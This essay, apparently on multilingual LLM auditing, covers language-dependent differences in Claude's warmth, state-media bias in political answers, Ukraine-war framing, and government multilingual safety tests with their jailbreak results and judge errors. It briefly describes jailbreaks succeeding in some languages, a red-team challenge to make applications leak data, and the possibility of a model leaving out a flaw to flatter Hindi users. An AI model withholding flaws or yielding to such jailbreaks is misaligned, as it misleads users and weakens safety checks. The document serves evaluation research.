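Equivalent replies in different languages needn't match word for word, and some differences are desirable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a test that several governments ran together, notes that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to be indirect because a flat no would seem impolite. An indirect refusal is equivalent to a direct one if the model withholds the same information.

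Local law can also change the right answer. One prompt was meant to test whether models respect the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese replies, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. But the team had translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, where different law applies. A user's language doesn't reliably show which country's law applies, so a model that assumed every Russian speaker lived under Russian law would mislead many of them.

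Differences between languages in a model's facts, refusals, honesty and political judgments are harder to justify. The Volga is longer than the Danube whatever language the question is asked in, yet Llama-2 got many more facts right in English than in Russian.

### Warmth in Hindi, rigour in Russian

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* was the source of press reports in July 2026 that Claude behaves differently in different languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, split equally across 20 languages and three versions of Claude. A Claude model labelled each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, and the researchers reduced the labels to four scales.

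Claude's responses differed most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where Claude joked more and affirmed people's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of the plan's quality.

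The researchers compared real conversations instead of running that experiment. People who write in Hindi and Russian ask for different things, so the researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The four scales captured only about 15 per cent of the variation left after this adjustment. The Decoder also points out that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the family under study. If Sonnet detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, some of the measured difference comes from the labelling. Anthropic tested for such a bias but couldn't rule it out.

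The main difficulty for an auditor is that the scale combines style with substance, running from positive framing at one end to accuracy and transparency at the other. An average position on it can't show whether Claude would praise the Hindi business plan before pointing out its fatal flaw, which is a difference in style, or leave out the flaw, which is a failure of honesty. An auditor could tell the two apart by giving Claude the same plan, with a known flaw, in both languages.

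When a model answers differently in Russian, its answers aren't necessarily closer to what Russians think. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with surveys of people in the corresponding countries. The judgments varied with the language, but this variation did not preserve the real moral differences between countries.

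### Answers about governments

Political answers vary more systematically with language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models political questions about China in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government over 75 per cent of the time, according to Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026). If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

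The researchers also compared 37 countries whose national language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the state had more control of the media, models portrayed the government more favourably in the national language than in English. That is only a correlation, but the Chinese case supports a causal explanation. Waight and colleagues found that training datasets contained text the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they gave an open model further pretraining on such text, its answers about Chinese institutions and leaders became more positive.

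Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.5. The audit covered 38 countries and found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less open media. Such percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, but not by how much, so a slightly kinder adjective counts the same as open propaganda.

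### The war in Ukraine in three languages

Questions about Russia's war in Ukraine are a demanding test because Russian and Ukrainian are closely related languages, but the two governments' accounts of the war differ widely. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) had a model analyse a document from Ukrainian civil society, using equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The Russian analysis portrayed the activists as an illegitimate elite undermining a democratic mandate, much as Russian state media might. The Ukrainian analysis treated them as legitimate participants in a democratic dispute. The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single document.

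In a larger comparison, *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models adapted from it, Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian and Saiga for Russian. Each of ten prompts paired a well-documented position with a Russian state narrative, such as the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, and asked the model to divide 100 per cent between the two. They wrote every prompt in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats, an analytical one that asked for ranked arguments before the percentages and a conversational one that asked for a short summary.

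With analytical prompts in Russian, Saiga gave the documented position an average of 78 per cent, MamayLM 77.5, Gemma 70 and Lapa 50.5. Saiga, the model adapted for Russian, therefore rejected the Russian narratives most firmly, and Lapa, one of the two adapted for Ukrainian, rejected them least. On the Nazi claim, Saiga gave the documented position 95 per cent and Lapa gave it 30. Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's training text contained little political argument, but they did not examine that text.

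They also conclude that Lapa moves further from the facts as the language changes from English to Ukrainian to Russian. Their evidence is that it scored 9.5, 12 and 18.5 points below the average of the four models in those languages, respectively. But they calculated that average separately for each language, so Lapa could have given the same answers throughout and fallen further behind because the other models did better in Russian.

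The gap between two models doesn't have this problem, because the average cancels out. Saiga was above the average by 5.5 points in English, 7 in Ukrainian and 9 in Russian, so its lead over Lapa was 15, 19 and 27.5 points respectively. An auditor who compared the two models only in English would have seen little more than half of the gap that people using them in Russian would encounter.

The format also affected the answers. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave that position 75 per cent in the conversational format and 35 per cent in the analytical one, although the analysis it had just written rated the evidence for that position as stronger. A change of format can evidently move an answer as far as a change of language, so an audit with one format per language could easily confuse the effects of format and language.

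Chance variation can also look like an effect of language. Kamińska and Klynina mention an earlier audit of commercial chatbots in which the same question got accurate answers in some sessions and false ones in others. An auditor should therefore ask the question several times in each language before attributing a difference to Russian. Questions with a definite answer also help. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) included one, "Did Russia invade Ukraine in 2014?", in the same three languages.

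### Does the language matter more than the model?

A Russian study from August 2026 suggests that the language of a question influences the answer more than the choice of model does (Герцен, 2026, *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, "Russian scientists have studied AI's cultural code"). The study also found that models absorb cultural values from the people who train them, and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately.

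A ranking like this depends on which models and questions the researchers compare. If the models are much alike, language will seem to matter more. The model mattered a great deal in *Friend or Foe?*, where Saiga and Lapa differed by 27.5 points in the same language despite sharing a base model. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026), telling a model to take a particular country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of people there than prompting it in their language did. Doing both worked no better than giving the instruction in English.

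Even so, the advice from Skolkovo, a Russian business school that studied the same two Russian models, seems sound. The school advises companies to test a chatbot separately in every language, because a tone set by the developer's instructions may appear in one language and not in another.

### Governments test safeguards together

The most thorough comparisons of safety behaviour come from a group of government institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, tested Llama 3.1. According to Korea AISI's summary, it showed that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods. Two larger exercises followed. Vij and colleagues describe the second exercise, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)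 describes the third, which tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Results first published | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| What the models did | Answered prompts | Carried out tasks with simulated tools |
| Languages besides English | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
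| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average success of the two models | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Judge models' disagreement with people | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

Neither exercise included Russian. The institutes chose languages in which they had fluent staff, and the Network has no Russian member.

In the second exercise, institutes translated over 6,000 prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. People then judged whether each reply was acceptable (relevant and not harmful). Results in all nine languages were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to jailbreaks only about half the time.

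These gaps are far smaller than the gap in refusals that Aziz and colleagues found between high- and low-resource languages. The two tests used different prompts and languages, and the institutes' prompts included harmless ones. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, the highest-scoring language beat English by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

Similar averages can also hide differences between individual replies. When only one of the English and Cantonese replies to a prompt was acceptable, it was about equally likely to be either one. In an invented example, a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts in each language, but only 2 prompts fail in both. The failure rates are identical, yet 16 prompts get an acceptable reply in only one language. An auditor who fixed only the English failures would leave 8 Cantonese failures in place.

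### What went wrong in the tests

The judge models were unreliable in some languages. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Disagreement was at most 5 per cent in four of the ten languages. Disagreements arose most often when the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

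An error rate of 10 to 19 per cent is as large as the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so an auditor who used only the judge could find a false gap or miss a real one. The published safety results are more reliable because they rely on the human labels, but most languages had few annotators. In the third exercise, the model judges were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Their judgements alone would make responses in Mandarin look less safe than they were, and responses in most other languages look safer. Researchers could avoid this problem in many multilingual studies by having people evaluate at least a sample in every language, as *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* recommends.

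Translation caused further trouble. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin. For agents, a translator might change a person's name in the task but not in the simulated tool that had to look it up, and the tool would then fail. Such failures lowered the scores because the pass rate was

pass rate = (tasks that people marked as passed) ÷ (all tasks),

and the tasks that didn't pass included ones that were impossible to assess. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. Even in English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in a failure to execute them. A pass rate of 23 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 77 per cent of cases, and a language in which a model is merely less competent will look less safe.

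The third exercise was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40 per cent, the margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Overall performance was better in English, but only one of the two models showed this difference. Seah and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

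Who designs a test matters as well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that in the second exercise Kenya annotated and analysed the Swahili replies but did not choose the models or define the measures. Kenya had slightly more influence on the third exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

The third exercise is the Network's most recent multilingual round. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that when the Network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance on good practice and planned to focus next on agents. Singapore has continued multilingual testing in another form. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an event at which over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages.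 The organisers found the applications' multilingual protections inadequate.

### Three hundred clean trials in English

Suppose an auditor sends a model 300 English requests, chosen independently from the kind it will receive, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

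(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.0099.

If an audit finds no failures in about 300 English trials, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the English failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Kamińska and Klynina ran every prompt five times, but their models always chose the most probable token, so all five runs gave the same percentages and counted as one. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests would likewise not count as 300 independent trials. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the rare request that works.

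For Russian, the result sets no bound at all. A model that never failed in English and always failed in Russian would pass the same audit. To say anything about Russian, the auditor has to assume a limit d on how far the Russian failure rate can exceed the English one:

Russian rate ≤ English rate + d.

If d is zero, the Russian rate is also below 1 per cent, and if d is 6 percentage points, it is below 7 per cent.

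The evidence that Russian resembles English supports only the looser kind of assumption. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal rates differed by at most six points, which is close enough for most purposes but six times the bound the auditor started with. The shared refusal direction makes a very large gap less likely but doesn't provide a numerical limit.

An auditor could better support the assumption by giving the model the same requests in both languages and counting those it handles safely in English but not in Russian. But an auditor who did this with 300 requests and found no Russian failures would have tested Russian directly and would no longer need the assumption. The assumption saves work only when the auditor takes d from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the model. Even then, later training could widen the gap. Lapa and Saiga came from the same base model and ended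 up almost twice as far apart in Russian as in English.

When a language is important, it is usually simpler to test the model in that language, in this case by running the 300 trials in Russian. The model should reason in the same language during the trials as it will in use, because the reasoning language changed how often attacks succeeded in Tam and colleagues' tests. The auditor should also have Russian speakers check the judge's verdicts. If the judge misses half of the failures in Russian, 300 trials with no detected failures put the failure rate below 2 per cent rather than below 1 per cent.
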